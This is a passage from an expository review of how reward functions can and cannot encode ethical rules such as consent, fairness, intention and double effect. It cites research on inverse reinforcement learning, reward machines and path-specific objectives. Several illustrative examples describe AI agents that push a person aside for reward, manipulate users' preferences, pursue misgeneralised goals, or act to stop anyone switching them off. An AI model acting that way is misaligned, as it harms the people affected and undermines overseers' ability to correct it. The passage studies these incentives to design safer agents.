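Dreier's claim is also of limited practical use, because it is about theories that agree in every possible case, and nobody has tested an agent in every possible case. The two agents in the shop agreed at a price of 30 and disagreed at 45. What an agent does in a new situation depends on which terms are in its reward and how large they are, which may not be clear from its past behaviour. So even a designer who cares only about verdicts has a reason to care which terms produced them. Keeping the terms separate also helps when the rules change. If the care home lifts its smoking ban, a designer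 who kept R_rules separate can delete one penalty, but one who inferred a single reward function from the carers' behaviour would have to find out how much of their reluctance to let residents smoke came from the ban and how much from concern for the residents' lungs.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is a mistake to start from preferences at all. They describe a "preferentist" approach in which people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They object that people construct their preferences by weighing reasons and values, so a preference leaves out what the person weighed. Like some critics of the reward hypothesis, they doubt that all values are comparable, and they add that expected utility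 theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

Inferring preferences from behaviour adds difficulties. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations of behaviour can't rule out absurd ones. For example, the same behaviour fits both a person who tries to satisfy their preferences and a person with the opposite preferences who tries to frustrate their own.

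Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They object that current methods fail to distinguish people's judgements about a particular norm from their preferences all things considered. The old man in the care home may badly want to smoke in the lounge and still agree, if asked, that a care robot shouldn't let him. A designer who asks only which outcome he prefers will record his wish to smoke there but not his judgement about what the robot should allow.

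They don't reject rewards altogether, and accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Their paper is deliberately broad, and they say they don't aim to settle any one point decisively. Even with agreed standards, a designer would still have much of the same work to do. The residents might agree that the robot should keep their secrets and keep them safe, and one of them might then tell it in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart pills. If the designer turns both standards into penalties and adds them up, the robot will again choose whichever action has the smaller total penalty.

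## Rules that depend on the past, and the limits of Markov rewards

To keep the resident's secret about her heart pills, the robot has to remember that she told it in confidence. A Markov reward, which is a reward function of the form R(s, a, s′), can depend on the past only if the state records it. The state in the shop example records enough, because it includes whether the agent has paid. But many ethical rules depend on other past events, such as who consented, who made a promise and who has already had a turn.

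### Taking turns

Arnold and colleagues show the problem with three abstract states and two norms. We can picture the states as the east wing, the kitchen and the west wing of the care home, with a robot carrying meals between them. Each wing leads only to the kitchen, and the kitchen leads to either wing. Under the first norm, a robot that has been in the east wing must go next to the kitchen and then to the west wing. Under the second, a robot that has been in the west wing must go next to the kitchen and then not to the west wing. The right choice in the kitchen therefore alternates between west and east.

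The state, however, is the same on every visit to the kitchen. In any finite decision process with a Markov reward, at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, and always makes the same choice in the same state. Arnold and colleagues conclude that such a policy would break the norms half the time, because a fixed choice matches only every second step of the correct sequence.

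The robot does even worse if we follow it along its own path. A robot that always goes west from the kitchen chooses correctly at most once, because after that it always arrives from the west wing and goes straight back. More generally, the robot is right only when its choice differs from its previous one. If it goes west with probability x, this happens 2x(1 − x) of the time, which is 18% at x = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50% at x = 0.5. So the best stationary policy is to flip a coin, which still breaks a norm on half the visits.

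If the designer rewarded both directions equally, alternating would be optimal, but so would never feeding the east wing.

### Consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a rule with more obvious moral importance, under which a care robot should help a person if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The state records any signal at the current step and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but not what the person currently wants.

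Kasenberg and colleagues wrote the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. With shorter names for the events, it is

G((given → ((X care) U withdrawn)) ∧ (withdrawn → ((¬X care) U given)))

G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", and A U B means that B eventually happens and A holds until it does. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Since "care" records what the robot did one step earlier, "X care" means that the robot gives care now. In words, once the person has consented, the robot gives care until they withdraw consent, and then gives none until they consent again.

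In each of 500 trials, a program that followed the rule perfectly produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward function from them, and Kasenberg and colleagues trained a robot on that reward. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

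Kasenberg and colleagues' set-up doesn't quite support their claim that the Markov property is to blame. A robot that has obeyed the rule so far can tell what the person wants from its own last action, so it will never break the rule if it responds to a signal when there is one and otherwise repeats that action. This policy is stationary, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can reward any stationary deterministic policy by giving +1 for the action it would take and −1 for any other.

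The algorithm probably failed for a different reason. It treated each of the six states as a separate feature, so the reward it inferred could depend only on which state the robot was in, not on whether the robot had repeated its last action. Because the signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, if giving care is better in one state under such a reward, it is better in all of them. The best policy is then to give care always or never, unless the two tie. Each of these policies is wrong about half the time, which is the middle of the range that Kasenberg and colleagues found.

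Their general point still holds in a slightly changed example, where the state no longer records whether the robot gave care at the previous step. The best stationary policy then follows a signal when there is one, guesses otherwise, and is wrong in 40% of the steps. The reward for repeating the last action is also flawed, because the robot receives it even for repeating a mistake. A robot that always gives care would receive an average of 0.8 per step from this reward, and one that flips a coin would receive 0, although both get consent wrong half the time.

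### Inferring the norm instead of the reward

Kasenberg and colleagues propose norm inference, a method that infers the norm itself by searching for a temporal logic formula that explains the demonstrations. A good formula is short, and the demonstrator follows it much better than an agent acting at random would. The second condition rules out formulas that any behavior would satisfy. The search uses genetic programming, which repeatedly varies the best formulas found so far.

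The method measures how badly an agent breaks a norm by counting the fewest steps we would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. Kasenberg and colleagues want long violations to count for more than short ones, but the method may not do this for the consent rule. Suppose a resident withdraws consent and the robot carries on for ten steps, until she consents again. If we delete the single step in which she withdrew consent, the rest of the record complies, so ten steps of unwanted care count for no more than one.

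They tested norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. In a 4-by-4 grid, they gave each square a random reward, computed the best policy and recorded 30 demonstrations of it. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. They then inferred norms from the demonstrations and had a second agent follow them. Over 50 trials, the second agent often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator without learning the rewards. This is presumably because a demonstrator with fixed rewards mostly heads for one good square and stays near it, which a short formula can describe.

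Kasenberg and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it has them. They conclude that looking for norms is safer than looking for rewards, because norm inference still works when demonstrators are maximising a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning doesn't work when they are following a norm. But they didn't run norm inference on the consent rule. They say that it could find the rule in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the formula is so complex.

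### Putting the past into the state

One solution is to add the missing information to the state. If the state recorded the person's last signal, an ordinary reward would work, with −1 for giving care after a refusal and −1 for withholding it after consent. In the kitchen example, recording which wing the robot has just come from would be enough.

This works whenever the designer knows the rule in advance. When the robot has to learn the rule, it is harder to know what to record. Recording everything won't work, because after 30 steps there are about 206 trillion possible sequences of signals, and the robot will see almost none of them twice. The consent rule only requires it to sort these sequences into two groups. Arnold and colleagues describe two ways to decide which distinctions to keep. Moral splitting starts with the ordinary states and divides those whose pasts differ in some morally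 relevant event, while moral grouping starts with whole histories and merges those that don't differ in this way.

An automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, can do the splitting. Algorithms can turn a temporal logic formula into an automaton that tracks exactly the history the formula depends on. The agent then chooses actions based on the states of both the world and the automaton. Norm inference builds an automaton for every formula it considers, so it infers what history to track along with the rule itself.

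Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, built the same idea into the reward function. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states. At each step, it receives a list of the relevant events that just occurred, uses them to select its next state, and supplies the reward function to use from then on. In their example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where nothing earns a reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second state, in which arriving at the office earns 1. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends and it gets no reward.

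A reward machine for the consent rule needs only two internal states.

| Internal state | The person consents | The person withdraws consent | Reward for giving care | Reward for not giving care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Stay | Move to "no consent" | 0 | −1 |
| No consent | Move to "consent" | Stay | −1 | 0 |

The formula doesn't specify which state the machine starts in, so the designer also has to choose whether the robot may touch somebody who hasn't signalled anything yet. Most people would want the machine to start in the no-consent state, except perhaps when the person is unconscious.

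The agent can use the machine to learn faster. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, the agent works out after each step what reward it would have received in each of the machine's other internal states, and learns from those imagined experiences as well as the real one. A robot that gives care with consent would then also learn that the same action loses reward without consent, so it would need to violate the rule less often while learning it.

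A daily penalty for an unpaid debt requires a record of the theft, which a reward machine can also keep by staying in a state called "owes 45 dollars" until the agent pays. However, the machine has a finite number of internal states, so it can't count without limit. Suppose the robot has to visit two residents equally often. If neither can get more than 10 visits ahead of the other, the machine needs 21 internal states. If the gap can grow without limit, no finite number is enough.

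Many fairness rules also depend on the past. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that whether a decision is fair often depends on earlier decisions, and that we often need to judge fairness along the way, not only at the end. A robot that visits one resident every day for a year and the other every day for the next year has treated them equally by the end, but the second resident has gone a year without a visit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* keeps the record small by giving older events less weight. If each past visit counts for 10% less with every step, a resident's running total can never exceed 10, however long the robot works. A visit from 20 steps ago then counts for only 12% of a new one. This seems reasonable for visits, but not for promises, which don't become less binding with age.

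None of these methods identifies which parts of the past are relevant. Somebody has to write the function that turns raw experience into a list of events such as "the person consented", which is difficult when people consent with a nod or by holding out an arm. Norm inference has the same problem, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge, because it can only combine events that it already has names for. A designer can guess that consent, promises and debts will matter without knowing the exact rules about them, so Kasenberg and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that knowing which parts of the past will matter to an unknown norm is almost the same as knowing the norm. But a designer who didn't think of promises would build a robot that can't learn to keep them, however many examples it sees. A neural network with its own memory could learn what to remember, although Kasenberg and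 colleagues worry that nobody could then inspect what it was remembering.

Another limitation of ordinary reward machines is that they always give the same reward for the same sequence of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) deals with this by allowing rewards to vary at random, as they would if they came from an unreliable supervisor.

### Treating people alike

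Many rules require consistency without specifying which action to take. For example, robots may drive on either side of a corridor as long as they all keep to the same side. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward expresses a similar task, in which an agent in a grid may choose any of four directions but must always move in the same one.

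We can see why from a smaller case. A robot serves lunch to Ann and then to Ben. It must give pudding to both or neither, but the state at Ben's table doesn't record what Ann got. Write A₁ and A₀ for the rewards for giving Ann pudding and not giving it to her, and B₁ and B₀ for the same with Ben. For both fair policies to be optimal, A₁ + B₁ and A₀ + B₀ must both equal the highest possible total, M. The two unfair policies earn A₁ + B₀ and A₀ + B₁. These also add up to 2M, because they contain the same four numbers. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M, and the unfair policies are just as good as the fair ones.

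Abel and colleagues consider three ways in which a designer might specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have the same expected return, higher than that of every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that an agent might go through

For each of the three, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. (Abel and Ho later say the result shows that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, but an environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because a reward can pick out either action or make them tie.) They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment if one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none.

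They then ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. So the problem also arises outside specially constructed cases, though we don't know how often designers want sets like these.

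The designer of the lunch robot could reward giving pudding to both. The robot would then be fair, but the reward would also fix which fair policy it follows, which becomes a problem once we add the rule to the robot's own goal. Ideally, R_rules would treat giving pudding to both and giving it to neither equally, so that the choice between them depended on R_own. The robot could then skip pudding when it is running late, for example. With a Markov reward, the designer has to make that choice in advance.

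Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible by a reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which care home the robot will work in may therefore have no correct reward to give it, even if each home has one.

### What a reward assumes about our preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. They suppose that the designer can compare histories, meaning complete records of what an agent observed and did, and gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each axiom, the last column of the table gives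 an ethical view that conflicts with it.

| Axiom | What it requires | A view that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, we prefer one or are indifferent | Justice and mercy are not comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | In some dilemmas, every option is worse than another |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which we prefer | Flipping a coin between two people in equal need is better than just picking one |
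| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain justifies even a tiny chance of killing somebody |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of our preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Giving care is right after consent and wrong after a refusal |

The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, and the fifth is new. Under the fifth, an earlier event can make us care less about what comes next, but it can't reverse which continuation we prefer. The consent rule requires such a reversal, as do rules about promises, debts and taking turns.

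If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward can still be defined as the amount by which the latest step changes the utility of the whole history. Computing it may require remembering all of that history, which is why Bowling and colleagues wanted the fifth axiom. History-dependent rules are therefore a problem only for Markov rewards.

Bowling and colleagues also prove a version of their result in which the preferences belong to the designer, who may observe more than the agent does. If a nurse who remembers that the resident refused care gave the robot its reward, the nurse's record, rather than the robot's, would have to satisfy the axioms. The robot would still need to remember the refusal in order to respect it, because otherwise it could not tell some situations in which it gains reward from others in which it loses reward.

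Bowling and colleagues use their theorem to examine the examples by Abel and colleagues. Tasks like the one with the puddings violate the fifth axiom, and recording more in the state solves the problem. In the other kind of example, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they lead to identical histories and must have the same value. Bowling and colleagues see this as a reasonable assumption about what goals are. But suppose one agent would never steal, while another would steal from an unlocked shop but has never come across one. Someone who cares about character would say that only the first is honest, and no reward for what actually happens can distinguish them.

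A strict ban on killing violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops that axiom and shows when preferences need a reward made up of several numbers in strict order of priority. With such a reward, the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single number. The paper assumes that preferences don't depend on the past, so its result covers absolute bans but not rules that depend on earlier consent.

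### Sharing, caution and keeping options open

Which tasks a reward can express depends a lot on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies in the right order, not just to put the right one at the top. Their reason is that training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also needs to rank the better of two imperfect policies higher.

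By this standard, a reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate describe this result as a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. The result rules out strict priorities, which seems to contradict the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that suitable weights can reproduce any order of values. Both can be true, as an example with three policies shows.

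| Policy | Expected violations | Own return | Total, λ = 20 | Total, λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | 1 | 10 | −10 | −110 |
| Reckless | 1.1 | 20 | −2 | −112 |

If avoiding violations has strict priority, the careful policy is best and the reckless one is worst. A weight of 20 ranks the careful policy first, which is all that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues need. But it ranks the reckless policy above the careless one, so an agent that never discovers the careful policy will learn to be reckless. A weight of 120 ranks all three policies correctly. No weight does so for every possible policy, because policies can also choose partly at random, and two such policies can differ in expected violations by an arbitrarily small amount.

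When the goal is to help the worst-off person, a weighted sum can fail to single out even the best policy. Suppose a robot visits either Ann or Ben at each step, and whoever it visits gains 1. It should divide its visits equally to make the worse-off of the two as well off as possible. If Ann's gains have more weight than Ben's, the robot always visits Ann. If the weights are equal, visiting only Ann gets the same total as dividing the visits. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for policies judged by how many targets they meet and for goals pursued under a constraint.

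Rules about accumulated harm have the same difficulty. A second fall in a month may be much worse for a frail resident than the first, so a designer might want the penalty to be the square of the number of falls. The first fall would then subtract 1 from the robot's total reward, the second 3 and the third 5. A Markov reward has to subtract the same amount each time, unless the state counts the falls. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this limit for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, the return from one equals the return from the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't make the robot more cautious about large losses by switching to a Markov reward whose return is a nonlinear function of the original return and keeps the same ranking.

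Counting the falls also adds information about the past to the state, and recent work generalises this method. Abel and Ho mention a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which agents can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a set range. This would suit a rule that limits how much painkiller a resident receives.

Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks concerns what the agent could do. One example is the instruction always to be able to return to the starting state, which doesn't require the agent to actually return. They call such tasks modal, and define a modal reward as one that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way as a modal reward, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes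 no real difference.

Many rules about respecting people's freedom are modal, meaning that they concern what people could do. A care robot shouldn't leave a resident unable to get out of her room, even if she had no plans to leave. Penalising the robot for locking her door would be wrong in a room with a second exit, and it wouldn't stop the robot from blocking the doorway with a trolley. The considerate agents described earlier avoid both problems by estimating V(s′), what others can still achieve from the state the agent leaves behind. That estimate has to change when the building changes, so the robot needs a model of its surroundings as well as a reward.

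### People who look ahead differently

The combined reward assumes that its parts share a discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what happens when they don't. Its example is a person torn between work and play, but it also fits the old man and his cigarettes. Suppose a cigarette adds 0.5 to his pleasure, and pleasure has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's cigarette matters half as much as today's. A day without smoking adds 0.3 to his health, and health has a discount factor of 0.9. The robot adds the two discounted totals.

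| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Smoke every day | 1.00 |
| Never smoke | 3.00 |
| Smoke today, then stop | 3.20 |
| Smoke today and tomorrow, then stop | 3.18 |

The best plan is one last cigarette today. But tomorrow the robot faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it chooses one last cigarette again. If it recalculates every day, the man smokes every day, which is the worst of the four plans. The best plan depends on the past, because the robot has to remember that the man has already had his last cigarette.

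Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the agent's preferences about tomorrow don't change when tomorrow comes. He also assumes that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every objective does, which by Harsanyi's theorem makes it a weighted sum of the objectives. If every objective has nonzero weight, the combination must have the same discount factor as each of them, so no Markov combination can meet all these conditions when the objectives' discount factors differ. This affects any rule that weighs people's present wishes against their long-term interests, or the wishes of people with different degrees of patience.

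The designer could avoid this problem by using a single discount factor, as most designers do by default. But with 0.9 for both objectives and the same daily rewards, smoking every day is worth 5 and never smoking is worth 3, so the robot would always give the man cigarettes. To prevent that, the designer would also have to change the weights, and would be overriding how the man himself feels about the future.

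Pitis's own solution lets the weights change with time, which requires the agent to remember one extra number for each objective. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, pleasure has a weight of 0.5 and health a weight of 0.9. Smoking another cigarette and then stopping is now worth 2.68, and stopping at once is worth 2.70, so the robot keeps to the plan.

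The drawback is that the first day's priorities then govern every later day. If the man learns that he has only a few months to live, the robot will still give his pleasure almost no weight. Pitis therefore suggests a compromise, called historical discounting, in which the old weights gradually fade and current ones replace them. He tested it on a version of the work-and-play example in which the person comes to value occasional play. When the old weights faded very slowly, the agent played once, worked for 50 steps and then played every ten steps. Judged by the person's original priorities, this plan was worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the best possible plan. When the old weights faded at once, the agent played for the first five steps, and the value fell to 2.635. Pitis's axioms don't determine how quickly the weights should fade, which is a moral question about how far people's earlier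 wishes should bind them.

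## Intentions, means and outcomes

Recording more of the past doesn't help a reward function distinguish between intentions. Ruth took the old man to the garden bench to please him, and the colleague did so to annoy another resident, but their histories are identical. Even a reward function that depends on everything that has happened so far gives them the same return.

People judge actions with the same outcome differently depending on the intention. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a person getting up from a chair. We may blame them more if they meant to hit the person than if they were eager to answer a question. Arnold and colleagues add that a full account of an action often includes what the agent would have done in other circumstances, for instance why it took a risk that it wouldn't ordinarily take. A reward based only on what happened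 leaves out both the agent's intention and what it would have done in other circumstances.

### Luck

The same choice can also lead to different rewards. A thief gets 59.9 if it escapes with the trinket and −40.1 if it gets caught. If the shop catches one thief in ten, the average reward for stealing is 49.9.

Philosophers call this moral luck when it affects how we judge people. For example, we blame a drunk driver who hits a child more than one who gets home safely. In reinforcement learning, luck averages out in the long run because the optimal policy depends only on expected returns, but it still affects what the agent learns from each attempt. Suppose the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If its estimate for theft is 49.9, an escape raises it to 50.9 and an arrest lowers it to 40.9. Somebody reading the log of rewards would think the theft that ended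 in arrest was much worse than the one that ended in escape.

Working with Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, defined a degree of blameworthiness that leaves luck out. It uses the probabilities that the agent assigned before acting. For a bad outcome φ, the blameworthiness of action a compared with an alternative a′ is

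max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)) · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is what an action costs the agent, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. In one of their examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If it pulls, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If pulling costs nothing extra, an agent that doesn't pull has a degree of 0.8 for the sixth death. For the other five deaths its degree is 0, because it couldn't have prevented them.

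A designer could use this idea to penalise risks instead of accidents. The care robot that delivered medicine had a 0.3% chance of a collision on each fast delivery. Ignoring costs, its blameworthiness compared with staying at the charger is 0.003 for every fast delivery, whether or not the robot hits anybody. Subtracting 0.003λ each time has the same expected effect as subtracting λ after each collision, and the robot would learn from it far sooner. But the designer has to know the probability of a collision in advance.

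### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Intentions become especially controversial when an agent does harm in the course of doing good. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, permits an act with a good effect and a bad one only if

- the act is not wrong in itself
- the agent intends the good effect and merely foresees the bad one
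- the bad effect is not the means to the good one
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, illustrate the difference between a means and a side effect with two cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will hit one man. In the first case, the side track leads away, so the five would survive even if the man weren't there, and his death is a side effect. In the second, the track loops back towards the five, and they survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley, so the agent uses him as a means. People tend to judge throwing the switch less permissible in the second case.

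In both cases, a reward of −1 for each death gives −1 for throwing the switch and −5 for doing nothing. The cases differ in what would have happened without the man, which a record of who died doesn't contain. Whether an agent has kept a rule against using people therefore depends on how the environment works as well as on what happened in it. The same is true of the rule that a robot must leave a resident able to get out of her room.

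### Defining intention with counterfactuals

Several researchers have defined intention by asking how an agent's choice would change if its action no longer affected some outcome. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent a decision as an influence diagram, a graph that links the agent's choices to events and the events to its utilities. They find the policy with the highest expected utility, remove some of the events from the diagram and solve it again. The agent intended those events if removing all of them changes the best policy but removing fewer of them doesn't. In the side-track trolley case, the agent still throws the switch when they remove the man from the diagram, but not when they remove the five people.

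Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner extended the approach to agents that are unsure how the world works. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have taken its action had the action not affected that outcome. Their full definition also requires the outcome to be the best possible under the agent's policy.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this last requirement can misidentify what an agent intends. Suppose a program that recommends videos earns reward for viewing time, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The program can't make anyone fall asleep. Yet under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, and doesn't intend to keep an awake user watching, even though it chooses videos for that purpose.

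Under Ward and colleagues' own definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that outcome certain to follow from the other action too. Formally, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes meets the condition. (They also restrict Y to particular circumstances, so that an agent doesn't intend something that would have happened by chance anyway.)

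We can apply this to the trolley problem, with a utility of −1 for each death. Throwing the switch is then worth −1. The table shows what not throwing it would be worth if we fixed one outcome in advance.

| Outcome fixed in advance | Not throwing, side track | Not throwing, loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| The five survive | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | −6 | −1 |
| The man dies | −6 | −6 |

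The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make not throwing the switch worth at least −1. In both cases, the agent intends the five to survive. On the loop, it also intends the trolley to hit the man, because the collision would stop the trolley even if the agent didn't throw the switch. It doesn't intend his death in either case, since saving the five never requires more than the collision.

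Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reach the same verdict, which exposes an old difficulty for double effect that philosophers call the problem of closeness. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse that the agent wanted the man hit by a trolley but not killed. A designer using such a definition would have to forbid intending the collision as well as the death, and list other harms as carefully.

The definition does distinguish the two carers, because it depends on their utilities and what they would do in other circumstances, neither of which appears in their histories. If smoke were certain to reach the other resident's window anyway, the colleague would have no reason to go to the bench, but Ruth would still take the old man there.

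The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop anyone switching it off before it has finished, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed anyway. The definition allows for mistaken beliefs too. In a standard example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

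The law sometimes treats more outcomes as intended than Ward and colleagues' definition does. Under their definition, somebody who blows up a plane to collect the insurance doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, but lawyers would say that the bomber intended them indirectly, because the deaths were almost certain to follow. So a definition of intention doesn't determine which harms an agent should be held responsible for.

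There is some evidence that people reason in roughly this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 arrangements of the trolley problem, varying how many people were on each track and whether one was the agent's brother. A model that gave a weight of 0.8 to the inferred intention to harm and 0.2 to the number of lives saved had a correlation of 0.97 with the answers. However, all 11 arrangements used the ordinary side track, so the experiment tested how people infer whom an agent wants to save or kill, not whether they distinguish means from side effects. For the loop version of the problem, the researchers relied on earlier studies.

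### Testing what an agent intends

For a reinforcement learning agent, the utility in these definitions is its own reward. A care robot whose reward doesn't depend on whether residents are annoyed can't intend to annoy them as an end in itself, the way Ruth's colleague did. But it might annoy a man to make him leave the lounge so it can clean the floor faster.

If we don't know what an agent is maximising, we can change the environment and see whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. They describe an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers later put a coin in front of the agent, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in various places, did change course. Both agents would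 have earned the same reward on the original levels.

The test works best for an agent that adapts perfectly to every change, and it assumes that the tester and the agent understand the situation in the same way. When Ward and colleagues tried it on a language model, changing the prompt may have altered the model's goals as well as the outcome they meant to hold fixed. A thorough test would also have to consider every combination of outcomes, because an agent may have several reasons, none sufficient on its own. For example, someone might give to charity only because it helps people, impresses friends and reduces their tax bill all at once.

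### Removing the incentive to use people

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. A designer can therefore remove one of these links instead of penalising bad intentions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs.

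The method first works out how the delicate part would develop if the agent took some default action. It then calculates the reward for every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way, so the agent gets no reward for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes and collects the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes without trying to bring them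 about. (Pulling the person out isn't an option in the example.)

The researchers point out that a penalty of 11 for pushing would work just as well here, but their method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be. They tested it on a simulated recommendation system in which users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random. Removing an agent's incentive to change something is enough only if the agent is unlikely to damage it much by accident.

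The trolley problem shows how this method differs from the doctrine of double effect. Suppose we treat what happens to anyone on the second track as delicate, with leaving the switch alone as the default. In the loop case, the agent calculates as if the trolley will not hit the man. Diverting it would then not save the five, so the agent has no reason to throw the switch. In the side-track case, it throws the switch. Both choices avoid using the man as a means, as the doctrine requires. But if one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, the agent still throws the switch, killing five people to save one. Its calculation leaves out all harm on the side track, so it has no incentive to hurt or protect the people there. The method lacks the doctrine's fourth condition, that the good must justify the harm.

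The designer could restore some protection by penalising the diversion itself, since a penalty on an action doesn't depend on the delicate part. The designer would then again have to decide how large the penalty should be. The method also requires a model of what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments can't supply this model without further assumptions, although a simulator can.

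### Mistaking people's means for their ends

A reward learned from people's choices can also go wrong by treating people's own means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

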